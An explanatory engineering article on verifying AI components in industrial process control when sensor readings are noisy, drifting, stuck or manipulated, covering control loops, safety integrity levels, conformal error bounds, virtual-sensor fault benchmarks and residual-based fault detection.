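# Verifying that AI components in industrial control stay safe when sensor readings are wrong or manipulated

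## How industrial control works and where AI is used in it

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of physical processes, such as the level in a tank, the temperature of a reactor or the voltage on a power line. Engineers call the hardware and software that measure and control physical equipment operational technology, as distinct from a company's office computers. Factories, chemical plants and power systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) models in this technology to estimate quantities that are hard to measure, set valves, raise alarms and advise operators. These models all depend on sensor readings, which can be wrong because instruments drift, wear out and pick up noise, or because an intruder has altered the data. Verifying an AI component means showing that the plant stays safe even when readings are wrong, and how to do that depends on how the plant is controlled.

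### Once round the control loop

In a simple example of industrial control, water flows into a tank at a steady rate and leaves through a valve. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller has only this reading, not the true level. It compares the reading with the setpoint, the level the operators want, and computes a command for the valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the process. When it moves, the level changes, and the sensor sends a new reading. This repeating cycle is called a control loop. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

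Loops can also nest. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) describes chemical reactors in which a slow outer loop monitors the reactor temperature and passes a setpoint to a fast inner loop, which regulates the temperature of the jacket around the vessel.

The usual rule for computing the command is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Write e for the deviation, the reading minus the setpoint. Then

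u = u₀ + P·e + I·(sum of e over time) + D·(rate of change of e)

u₀ is the command that holds the process steady at the setpoint, and P, I and D are gains, numbers that an engineer tunes. The P term responds to the present deviation. The I term grows while a deviation persists, which removes a lasting offset. The D term responds to the trend, and most chemical processes do not use it.

In 2002, Desborough and Miller of Honeywell surveyed more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, and found PID in 98% of the regulatory ones. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026), a review of the leading scholars in control and robotics, still reports that the overwhelming majority of such loops use PID, but it cites the same survey, which is now 24 years old. Engineers had predicted in 1982 that PID would soon be obsolete, and made a similar prediction in 1989, according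 to slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University.

A PID controller cannot directly enforce a limit such as a maximum temperature, so the engineer can only tune the gains and leave a margin. Model predictive control handles limits explicitly. At each step, the controller takes the latest measurement and uses a mathematical model to predict the process over a set period. It searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function while keeping every predicted state within the limits. It then applies the first command, discards the rest and starts again with the next measurement. Refineries and chemical plants also use this method, typically with PID loops underneath.

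*Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (Christensen, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) tested PID and two forms of model predictive control on four connected water tanks with two pumps. The predictive controllers followed setpoint changes better when they had the schedule in advance. They handled disturbances only slightly better, and in simulations without advance notice, PID tracked the setpoint slightly more closely. A mismatch between a predictive controller's model and the plant can also leave the level permanently off target, so designers add an estimator that infers the unknown disturbance from the sensor readings.

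These rules run on rugged industrial computers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its inputs, executes a stored program, which may include PID, and sets its outputs. A distributed control system (DCS) links many controllers across one site, with a supervisory controller that sends them setpoints and collects their data. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Introductory Topics*, a chapter of her course at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that the boundary between PLCs and DCSs has blurred. She puts the typical life of an individual system at 15 to 20 years, so a new AI model is often added to much older equipment.

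### What stands outside normal control

Plants have safeguards beyond the control loop. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, describes how the layers of a process plant respond as pressure builds up. The control system regulates the pressure. If it fails, the pressure crosses a first threshold and an alarm alerts an operator to intervene. At a higher threshold, an automatic shutdown closes valves. If the shutdown comes too late, the pressure itself opens a mechanical relief valve, without electronics. The remaining layers are gas detection, emergency shutdown of the whole site and firefighting.

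Much of the automatic protection consists of interlocks, which are fixed logic that forces or blocks an action when a set condition is met. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, uses "interlock" only for logic that blocks a dangerous command from an operator or the control system, and "trip" for logic that forces a shutdown. An interlock in this narrower sense releases by itself once the condition clears, whereas a trip should normally stay in force until someone resets it.

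A safety instrumented system uses sensors, logic and actuators separate from those of the control system to bring a plant to a safe state when normal control fails. For example, it might stop the flow into a tank when the level passes the permitted maximum. The separation matters because the safety system may be needed precisely because the control system has failed. In practice, the separation is not always complete. Some modern designs let the two systems communicate, and operators responding to an alarm often rely on information from the control system that has just failed. If the controller and the alarm share a faulty level sensor, the level can rise without triggering an alarm.

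In a safe state, some operations may need to continue. Oil and gas facilities shut down to reach a safe state, but a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running, and some chemical reactions are safer to finish than to interrupt.

### Functional safety and its failure rates

The international standard IEC 61508 defines functional safety, in paraphrase, as the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on safety systems working correctly. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reproduces the exact wording. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, finds the official definition too vague to apply easily and narrows it to what active electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems achieve in response to hazardous situations. The standard is precise about safety functions, tying each one to "a specific hazardous event", such as the overflow of a particular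 tank.

Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of required reliability. If the function works continuously, or the plant needs it more than about once a year, the standard limits its rate of dangerous failures per hour. If the plant needs it less often, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or high demand) | Equivalent to one failure in about | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) |
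|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A shutdown function with a failure probability of 0.005 per demand falls in SIL 2 and can be expected to fail about once in 200 demands. If the plant needs it once a year, it would fail to prevent the hazardous event about once in 200 years. Process plants use several layers of protection, so they seldom need more than SIL 2 for any one function. Railway signalling has few other safeguards and works at SIL 4.

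The bands also separate ordinary control systems from safety systems. HSE does not accept a claimed rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a control system that is not safety-related. If demonstrating that the risk is tolerable depends on a lower rate for a controller, that controller is a safety system and must meet the requirements for one. This applies to both AI controllers and PID loops.

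Lundteigen distinguishes random hardware failures, which engineers can count, from systematic faults, which are part of the design and often missing from the failure-rate calculation. The SIL therefore also determines how much care must go into architecture, software and testing. A neural network that computes a bad valve command for some combination of readings has a systematic fault. It will compute the same command whenever that combination recurs, however reliable the chip is.

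### Four roles for AI

Plants commonly describe their networks using the Purdue model, a set of levels that Theodore Williams of Purdue University and his collaborators published in the early 1990s. Levels 0 to 3 cover operational technology, levels 4 and 5 cover office systems, and a buffer network separates the two groups. Plants use AI in four roles.

| Purdue level | What it contains | AI roles |
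|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that AI models use |
| 1 | PLCs and other controllers | Controller, virtual sensor, small fault detectors |
| 2 | Operator screens, supervision of one process or line | Virtual sensor, controller that adjusts setpoints, fault detector |
| 3 | Site-wide data storage and optimisation | Adviser to operators, fault and intrusion detector |
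| 4 and 5 | Office and company networks | Intrusion detector, language models as advisers |

A virtual sensor is a model that estimates an unmeasured quantity from other readings. The idea predates its AI versions. In the four-tank experiment, Christensen and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a standard statistical estimator, to infer unknown inflows from the measured levels. A neural network can learn a similar relation from plant records. Its estimate enters the control loop where a real reading would, and the controller cannot distinguish between the two.

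An AI controller may compute the valve command itself, as one has done on a distillation column at the Japanese company ENEOS, or it may leave a PID controller in place and adjust its settings. Brandner and Lucia trained a neural network by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) to choose the PID gains and the numerical values in the operating recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor. Experts had set the sequence of steps in the recipe, and the network did not change it. Performance was close to that of an optimal controller, and an engineer could still read the result as a recipe.

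Fault and intrusion detectors look for abnormal readings or network traffic, and they are used at almost every level. Joint guidance from the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) lists small pre-trained models on PLCs, models that monitor supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble, and models that combine plant and office data to find intruders. The guidance places AI that advises operators at level 3 and most uses of large language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant.

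The harm a model can do depends more on what stands between a wrong output and the valve than on the level at which the model runs. A calculation in a distant data centre can feed a loop at level 1, which Lundteigen calls less than ideal but part of a broad trend. When a model only advises, the barrier is the operator, and that is a weaker barrier than it may seem. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one in every ten times it is needed. There is little reason to expect better from an operator who has to notice bad advice without an alarm.

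### The parts of a safety claim

"The AI controller is safe" is too loose a statement to prove or refute. A usable claim has four parts.

The property specifies, in terms of physical quantities, what must never or must always happen. It usually comes from the hazardous event identified in the plant's risk analysis. The operating conditions are the starting states, range of inflows and modes of operation to which the claim applies. HSE likewise defines safety integrity as performance "under all stated conditions" within a stated period.

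The error bound is the largest sensor error that the claim allows for. Sensor error is the difference between the reported value and the true value, whatever its cause. Christensen and colleagues model the noise on their level sensors as normally distributed, which is a common choice. The bound is then hard to choose, because a normal distribution has no largest value and any finite bound leaves some errors outside it.

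The last part is the model of the process, a set of equations that predict how the plant responds to a command. For the four tanks, these equations are mass balances. The researchers measured the tank and outlet areas, fitted other parameters to data, and added a term for inflows that the equations otherwise miss. A proof about the model applies to the plant only to the extent that the model matches the plant's behavior.

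Such a claim covers every case within its assumptions but gives no probability, whereas a SIL specifies how often dangerous failures may occur. To derive a failure rate from the proof, someone has to estimate how often its assumptions fail. If sensor readings exceed the assumed error bound once in 1,000 hours, the proof alone cannot support a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻³ per hour, which is 100 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

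### A tank with a one-neuron controller

A small example makes the four parts concrete. Let h be the level in a tank in metres and h' the level one minute later. The model of the process is

h' = h + 0.1(1 − u)

where u is the opening of the outlet valve, between 0 (closed) and 2 (fully open). The inflow adds 0.1 m each minute. At u = 1 the outflow matches it and the level stays put. The target is 1.0 m, and the tank overflows above 1.5 m.

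The controller is a neural network with a single neuron. It takes the reported level y, multiplies it by 2, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero:

u = max(0, 2y − 1)

For reported levels from 0.5 m to 1.5 m, this is the same as u = 1 + 2(y − 1), which is PID control with only the proportional term, where u₀ = 1 and P = 2. Above 1.5 m, the formula gives a value greater than the valve's maximum opening, so the opening stays at 2.

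Suppose the sensor is perfect, so that y = h. For levels between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, putting the controller into the model gives

h' = h + 0.1(2 − 2h) = h + 0.2(1 − h)

and therefore h' − 1 = 0.8(h − 1). Each minute the distance from the target shrinks by a fifth. From 1.4 m the level falls to 1.32 m, then 1.256 m, and after ten minutes it stands at about 1.04 m. The factor 0.8 is positive, so the level never crosses the target and swings out on the other side. Below 0.5 m the valve stays shut and the level climbs by 0.1 m a minute until the formula above takes over. An empty tank needs 5 minutes to reach 0.5 m and another 18 to come within a centimetre of 1.0 m.

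The property is that the level never exceeds 1.5 m. The operating conditions are a starting level between 0 and 1.5 m, a steady inflow and a valve that obeys its commands. From any such level, the water moves towards 1.0 m without crossing it, so the tank does not overflow. The claim holds for this model with an error bound of zero.

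## How sensor errors arise, how they are bounded and what they do to AI components

The claim about the tank holds only if the sensor reports the true level, and no instrument does so exactly. Write e for the sensor error, so that the reported level is y = h + e. For reported levels between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, the model becomes

h' − 1 = 0.8(h − 1) − 0.2e

Each minute the controller still removes a fifth of the distance from the target, but it also moves the level by a fifth of the sensor error e, in the direction opposite to the error. Both the effect on the tank and what a safety claim can assume about e depend on how e behaves over time.

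### Kinds of sensor error

Random noise varies from one reading to the next and averages to zero. Engineers describe it with a distribution, whose standard deviation they estimate from repeated readings of a constant level. A claim can then include an assumption about how often errors of a given size occur. In the tank, independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm make the level vary around the target with a standard deviation of only 1 cm, because successive errors partly cancel.

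An offset is a constant error, for example from a bad calibration. If the setpoint is 1.0 m and the sensor reads 20 cm low, the level settles at 1.2 m while the display shows 1.0 m. Averaging readings does not help, and neither does the integral term of a PID controller, which brings the reading to the setpoint but leaves the true level wrong. A claim can be based on an assumed maximum offset if someone regularly checks the sensor against a reference.

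Drift is an offset that grows over time, as when deposits build up on a probe. The natural way to bound the error is to assume a maximum drift rate and multiply it by the time since the last calibration. A tank level sensor whose reading drifts down by 1 mm a day reads 9 cm low after 90 days. Without recalibration, the level in the tank would reach its limit of 1.5 m after about 500 days.

A stuck sensor keeps reporting the same value. If the reading freezes at 0.9 m, the controller holds the valve at 0.8, slightly less than the inflow requires, and the level rises by 2 cm a minute. Starting from 0.9 m, the level reaches 1.5 m in half an hour, while the sensor still reports an ordinary 0.9 m. A claim can limit this error by assuming that a check detects the fault within a set time. The level in this tank cannot change by more than 10 cm a minute, so if the check takes at most five minutes,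 the error cannot exceed 50 cm. When a reading is missing, many systems repeat the last value, which has the same effect as a stuck sensor.

A sensor that works properly can still give wrong readings when operating conditions change. Some level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and convert it to a height. If the liquid becomes 10% lighter, they read 10% low, and a controller with a setpoint of 1 m holds the level at 1.11 m. A virtual sensor has the same weakness, because the relation it learned from plant records may not hold for a new raw material, and the error is harder to see. A claim has to list the conditions it covers, and the error bound has to come from data collected under those conditions.

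A manipulated channel can report any value, including one that looks normal, so the only certain limit on its error is the sensor's measuring range. If that range is 2 m, the limit is useless for a tank that overflows at 1.5 m. Safety claims therefore usually assume that an intruder can alter only a certain number of channels. With three level sensors and at most one altered, the middle reading always lies between the two unaltered ones. The assumption that only one is altered fails if all three sensors send their data through one device that the intruder controls. An intruder may also alter training data, which is a particular problem for fault detectors.

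Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was the first publicly reported malware aimed at industrial control devices, according to MITRE's *Stuxnet* (2020). It attacked centrifuges while false data misled the operators, according to Control Global's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet*. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that intruders are studying controllers in the energy, water, chemical and other sectors, probably in preparation for disrupting them. The agencies list manipulated safety interlocks among the possible consequences.

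### Error bounds from data sheets and tests

The quickest way to get an error bound is from the instrument's data sheet, which typically lists accuracy, long-term drift and the effect of temperature. Suppose a level sensor is accurate to 5 mm, may drift by 4 mm between calibrations and may shift by another 6 mm over the plant's temperature range. These errors add up to 15 mm. Engineers often use the square root of the sum of the squares instead, about 9 mm, because independent errors seldom reach their limits together. A proof that has to cover every case must use 15 mm. Both figures apply only to a working instrument installed as the manufacturer intended, so neither covers a stuck reading or manipulation.

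To collect test data, an engineer compares the sensor's readings in the actual plant with a more accurate reference and records the errors. For a virtual sensor that estimates a concentration, the reference might be a series of laboratory samples. Engineers often set the error bound at three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this bound covers 99.73% of them, and at one reading per second about 233 errors a day fall outside it. Real errors often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and then the bound covers a smaller share.

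### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to derive an error bound from test data without assuming a distribution. The engineer records N calibration errors, ignores their signs and sorts them by size. The engineer also chooses a miss rate α, the share of future errors that may exceed the bound. As *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) sets out, the bound is then the j-th smallest calibration error, where

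j = (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up

With 999 calibration errors and a miss rate of 1%, j = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the bound is the 990th smallest error.

If the next error arises in the same way as the 999 calibration errors before it, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when all the errors are sorted by size. At ranks 1 to 990, it does not exceed the 990th smallest calibration error, so the rule's coverage is at least 99%, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

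A plant that takes one reading per second takes 86,400 a day, so a 1% miss rate means about 864 misses a day, or 36 an hour. The rule does not limit the size of a miss or prevent misses from clustering. Scattered misses may do little harm in a slow process, but 864 in a row would last more than 14 minutes.

Much lower miss rates require far more data. Under the rule, a finite bound requires at least 99 calibration errors for a miss rate of 1%, and at least 999,999 for one in a million. If a safety claim had to treat every miss as a dangerous failure and stay below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1, a finite bound at one reading per second would require about 360 million calibration errors, or more than 11 years of readings.

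The 99% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, whereas a plant uses only one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) therefore sets a higher coverage target than the claim needs. The designer adds √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) to the target to be confident at level 1 − β that a single set gives the claimed coverage. For N = 999 errors and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, which would raise the target from 99% to an impossible 102.9%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 15,000 calibration errors. However, the formula is very conservative. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of a bound from 999 of them typically differs from 99% by only about 0.3 points.

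For a control loop, it can be more useful to bound the errors over a whole run than in a single reading. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) treats the sequence of errors in one run as a single sample. With the chosen probability, the resulting bound holds at every sampling time in a new run. If each run lasts a day and the miss rate is 1%, about one day in 100 contains any misses, compared with 864 misses on an average day under the reading-by-reading rule. However, the bound is larger, and data collection is slower because the engineer needs at least 99 full days for which the true values are known.

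### When new data no longer resemble the calibration data

The counting argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined data is equally likely. If the sensor has developed an offset of 20 cm since calibration, the new error will probably be among the largest, and the 99% figure no longer holds. The calculation does not reveal this, because the true value is seldom known during operation.

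Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in a plant. Readings taken one second apart share the same temperature, raw material and stage of drift, and 999 of them cover less than 17 minutes of operation. Calibration data from summer may not represent winter. Changing the controller can also break the condition, because the new controller may take the process to levels or temperatures where the sensor behaves differently. For this reason, the guarantee in *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* applies only if the same closed loop generates both the calibration runs and the new run. Retraining the AI controller can therefore invalidate the old error bound.

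*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) describes one of two partial remedies, weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration errors from conditions like the present ones. It works if the engineer knows how conditions have shifted, for example that the plant now runs hot twice as often. It cannot help with conditions missing from the calibration data.

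The other remedy is adaptive conformal prediction, which *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses to re-estimate the bound during operation. The bound grows after a miss and shrinks after a run of hits. This keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even when conditions change, but the bound grows only after misses have occurred. The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction, which is realistic for a model that predicts the next reading but much less so for a virtual sensor whose true value comes from a laboratory once a day.

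Neither remedy covers manipulation. An intruder can wait until engineers have collected the calibration data before altering the readings, so past errors do not predict future ones. Conformal prediction suits noise and slow changes already present in the data. A claim about manipulation still requires an assumed limit on the number of altered channels.

### Virtual sensors with one faulty input

An error bound on a physical sensor does not directly give a bound for a virtual sensor, because the model may amplify or dampen the error. The benchmark *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, September 2026) measured this effect on nine datasets. One comes from a simulated chemical plant, where 33 process variables are used to estimate one concentration. The others cover air quality, battery charge, heart rate, tyre temperature and the sideways speed of racing cars.

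The researchers corrupted one input at a time with ten types of fault, including noise, offset, two forms of drift, wrong scaling, outliers, and readings that were cut off at a limit or stuck. Each fault had 20 levels of severity, and at the highest level the offset was three times the input's normal standard deviation. They tested six models, then retrained one, a transformer called TST, in three ways intended to make it more robust. The table gives averages over the nine datasets.

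| Model | Error with faults, relative to its own error without faults | Error with faults, relative to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| TST, trained on worst-case inputs | 1.253 | 1.430 |
| TST, pretrained on simulated sensor faults | 1.272 | 1.318 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1.281 | 1.202 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.385 | 1.162 |
| PatchTSMixer (simple layers that mix the inputs) | 1.395 | 1.705 |
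| TST, trained with randomly removed sensors | 1.482 | 1.618 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent network) | 1.529 | 1.209 |
| TST (transformer) | 1.716 | 1.476 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 2.112 | 1.403 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data but also the most fragile, as faults more than doubled its error. An engineer who chose a virtual sensor by its accuracy in ordinary tests would have picked it. PatchTSMixer's error grew by only 40%, but it was already high on clean data, so PatchTSMixer had the largest error of all the models once a sensor failed.

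Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, did well by both measures without any special training. Brandt and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the models but did not test this explanation. A likely reason is that a tree only compares each reading with fixed thresholds. Once a false reading passes the last threshold, making it more extreme does not change the output, whereas in many neural networks the output can keep growing with the input.

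All three forms of retraining reduced the transformer's relative loss but made it less accurate on clean data. The version trained with randomly removed sensors lost so much accuracy on clean data that its average error under faults was higher than before. However, the same version did best in a separate test, where the researchers assumed that a detector had found the faulty sensor and replaced its reading with the average from the training data. Its error then rose by only 3.4%, but this figure depends on a perfect detector, which the benchmark did not include.

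Stuck readings raised the error most, by 92% on average across the models, compared with 7% for the mildest fault, a partial cut-off. The stuck sensor in this test reported a constant up to three standard deviations above normal, so the model lost all information from that input and also received a misleading value. A sensor that freezes at its last value would do less harm at first but would be harder to notice.

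A model can lose little accuracy on average and still fail badly under one particular sensor fault, which matters more for a safety claim. In the simulated chemical plant, six of the nine models lost no more than 1% of their accuracy on average, because most single faults matter little when there are 33 inputs. XGBoost lost 0.7% on average, but at least one combination of fault and sensor, at a quarter of full severity, made its estimate no better than always giving the average concentration.

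The benchmark also weights every fault, sensor and severity equally, so its averages do not predict how often a virtual sensor will fail in a plant. It does not cover manipulated readings or faults in several sensors at once, and it does not search for the worst possible readings, although researchers have done this for wind farms.

### Controllers with noisy and false readings

In a control loop, a wrong reading also affects the readings that follow. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, published in November, tested how noise affects a very simple control law in a simulated flow around a cylinder. The flow sheds vortices from alternate sides of the cylinder, which produces drag and a swinging sideways force called lift. Rotating the cylinder back and forth at the right moments weakens the vortices. The researchers extracted the law from a neural-network model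 of the flow:

rotation = 0.2 × cos(φ − 164°)

Here φ is the phase, meaning how far the flow is through its shedding cycle. The controller infers it from the lift signal. Without noise, the law reduced a combined measure of drag and lift by 3.83%. The researchers then added random noise to the lift signal without adjusting the law. At noise levels of about 12%, 29% and 59% of the signal's natural variation, the reductions were 3.83%, 3.76% and 3.63%, so the heaviest noise removed about a twentieth of the benefit. Each figure is an average over eight starting conditions.

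Two features of the law probably explain the result. First, the sensor determines only the timing of the rotation, while the rotation's strength stays fixed at 0.2, so a false reading can mistime a command but cannot make it larger. Second, Kong and Fresca found that the benefit changes gradually as the timing shifts, so small timing errors reduce it only slightly. The test covered only random noise, which averages out, whereas an error that shifted the estimated phase in one direction would mistime every command.

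A more complex controller in the same study, which used eight sensors and a neural network to calm a simulated chaotic wave, fared much worse. In one setting, noise about as strong as the signal roughly doubled the control cost, from 65 to 136 (lower is better). The researchers then placed a filter in front of the unchanged controller. At each step, the filter predicts the sensor values from its previous estimate and the last command, and gives the new measurement a weight of one tenth. In a test on eight starting conditions, the control cost was 75 with the filter and 135 without it. A conventional reinforcement-learning controller reached 72. The filter works because noise averages out over many readings, but it would not remove a constant offset.

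*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, June 2026) covered a wider range of errors. The simulation passed every reading of a simple plant through a channel with noise, lost data, random delays and slow drift. It also added three kinds of attack: a growing bias, amplified noise and a frozen reading. The AI adjusted either the gains of a PID controller or the weights in the objective of a model predictive controller, in both cases within fixed limits, and did not command the actuator itself.

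The researchers trained each type with two learning algorithms and four reward designs. The linear design penalizes the current deviation from the setpoint in proportion to its size, and the exponential design penalizes large deviations much more heavily. The progressive design rewards any reduction in the squared deviation from one step to the next. The Lyapunov design, named after a classical method for proving stability, rewards a reduction in

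V = (current deviation)² + λ × (accumulated deviation)²

where λ is a fixed weight. The Lyapunov design held up best, followed by the exponential, progressive and linear designs. Because V includes past deviations, the controller gains little from a quick correction that leaves a lasting error. The progressive design learned faster but was less robust to noise and delay. Model predictive control with adjusted weights was more resilient than PID with adjusted gains, but it took longer to train.

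These results are more useful for ranking than for estimating safety. Garcés and colleagues present them mainly as charts and leave stability guarantees to future work. One of their resilience scores is 1 minus the ratio of the squared deviation after the attack to that before it, with negative results set to zero. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy therefore scores zero, and a high score may reflect poor control before the attack as much as good recovery. If a controller has only one sensor and nothing to compare it with, no reward design can enable it to tell a slow bias from a real change in the process. As in the tank with an offset, the controller will hold the reading at the setpoint while the true value moves away.

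A controller can fail when operating conditions change, even if its sensors work well. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small neural network on two models of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, one detailed and the other simplified, without friction. Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation, and the one trained on the simplified model did so even on the detailed model.

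On the real apparatus, the controller trained on the simplified model failed in three of five runs. In the other two it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The controller trained on the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. Xu and Tran also simulated both controllers on the detailed model from 80,979 starting states. The controller trained on that model stabilized the pendulum from 57% of them, and the other from 20%. Their analysis suggests that one of the main reasons for the failures was that the simplified model left out friction on the cart.

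## Checking sensor readings before the AI uses them

Plant operators can have software check sensor readings before they reach the AI model. When a reading fails a check, the software can discard it, substitute a better value or raise an alarm. The simplest checks compare one sensor's reading with a fixed limit, while stronger ones need more sensors or a model of the process.

### Range and rate limits

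A range check rejects physically impossible values, such as a level of −0.2 m. A rate check rejects readings that change faster than the process can. The level in the tank can move by at most 10 cm a minute, so a jump from 1.0 m to 1.3 m within a minute probably means that the sensor or its connection is faulty. Too little change is also suspicious, because a working sensor nearly always shows some noise.

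The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices, a June 2021 list for control engineers, includes checks of this kind. One practice, reproduced in Inst Tools' *#12 PLC Best Practices*, recommends an alarm when an operation runs faster or slower than it physically should, or when nothing happens at all. Dale Peterson's *its out top 20 secure plc coding practices* (2021) gives paired signals as another example, since a valve cannot be both open and closed.

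Range and rate checks take only a few lines of code, but they accept a wrong reading if its value and rate of change are within normal limits. On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled during startup. The resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *API OSHA Recommendation*. The liquid had reached 30 m, fifteen times the normal level, while the level transmitter showed a safe 2.64 m and falling, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). A range check would accept 2.64 m, and a rate check would accept any gradual fall.

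### Voting among redundant sensors

Redundant sensors measure the same quantity, so software can compare their readings. Suppose three level sensors on the tank report 1.00, 1.58 and 1.61 m, all within the sensors' range. The average is 1.40 m, below the 1.5 m at which the tank overflows, although two of the three readings are above it. The median, or middle reading, is 1.58 m, which makes the one-neuron controller open the valve fully. If the controller used only the first sensor, it would leave the valve at its normal setting, as if the level were on target.

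With three sensors, a single wrong reading can shift the average by any amount, but the median stays between the two correct readings. If the two working sensors are accurate to 3 cm, the median is too. This is no longer guaranteed when two sensors fail. If 1.58 and 1.61 m were the false readings, the median would also be false.

Two sensors rarely fail together by chance, but a shared cause can make them. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given moment. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors are wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If one failure in twenty comes from a cause that affects all three, the figure rises to about 8 in 10,000, mostly because of the shared cause. For example, if all three sensors infer a tank's level from pressure, a lighter liquid makes them all read too low. Their readings still agree, so voting doesn't detect the error.

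Inst Tools' *#11 PLC Best Practices* recommends measuring the same quantity by different methods, because different kinds of instrument are less likely to fail in the same way. It also recommends adding up a flow over time and comparing the total with an independent measurement, which is a simple use of a process model.

### Comparison with a model of the process

For a tank, the model is a mass balance, in which the level rises at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base. If more liquid enters than leaves, the level cannot be falling. A reading like the one at Texas City can therefore contradict the flow measurements even though it looks normal on its own.

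The difference between a reading and the value that the model predicts is the residual, r. To make the prediction, the software needs to know the state of the process, meaning the quantities that determine how it will develop. In the example tank, the state is just the level. Starting each prediction from the latest reading would carry over that reading's error. Ignoring the readings altogether would let small errors in the model accumulate. State estimation combines the two:

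prediction = last estimate + 0.1(1 − u)

r = reading − prediction

new estimate = prediction + 0.2r

The weight does not have to be 0.2; a smaller weight suppresses more noise but makes the estimate respond more slowly to real changes that the model does not predict. A Kalman filter calculates the weight from the expected noise in the sensor and the process. An AI controller can use the resulting estimates instead of the raw readings.

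In the earlier example, the sensor freezes at 0.9 m while the true level rises by 2 cm a minute. After one minute, the model predicts 0.92 m, so the residual is −2 cm. It reaches −3.6 cm after two minutes and −4.9 cm after three, then levels off near −10 cm. At that point, the correction of 0.2 × 10 cm cancels the model's predicted rise of 2 cm a minute. The estimate stops rising while the water continues to rise, and the residual is the only remaining sign of the fault.

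### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest residual test raises an alarm when the size of the current residual, |r|, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10 cm, it would never detect the frozen sensor. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test instead adds up evidence over time:

S' = max(0, S + |r| − d)

S starts at zero. When it exceeds a threshold, the alarm sounds and S resets to zero. The allowance d is slightly larger than the average |r| in normal operation, so S keeps returning to zero while the sensor works.

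With d = 0.05, a threshold of 0.3 and a steady residual of 0.1, S grows by 0.05 at each step. At the sixth step S only equals the threshold, so the alarm comes at the seventh, when S is 0.35. The frozen sensor takes longer to detect because its residual builds up gradually. The alarm comes after 13 minutes, when the true level is 1.16 m and the tank is 17 minutes from overflowing.

A lower threshold or a smaller allowance would bring the alarm forward, but noise would then trigger more false alarms. The settings also determine how much error can remain hidden. As long as there is no alarm, the sizes of the residuals over n steps cannot add up to more than

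n × d + threshold

For one hour at one step a minute, this is 60 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 3.3 m, or an average of 5.5 cm per step. The simple test with a 10 cm threshold allows almost twice that average. Even so, at a weight of 0.2, small residuals totalling 3.3 m could move the estimate 66 cm from the true level, more than the 50 cm between the target and the rim of the tank.

### False alarms and undetected error

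Researchers usually rate detectors by the share of attacks they detect at a given rate of false alarms. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, pointed out that this measure is of little use when the intruder knows the detector and stays below its threshold, because the share detected is then zero by definition. They proposed plotting the average time between false alarms against the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause. The better detector allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms.

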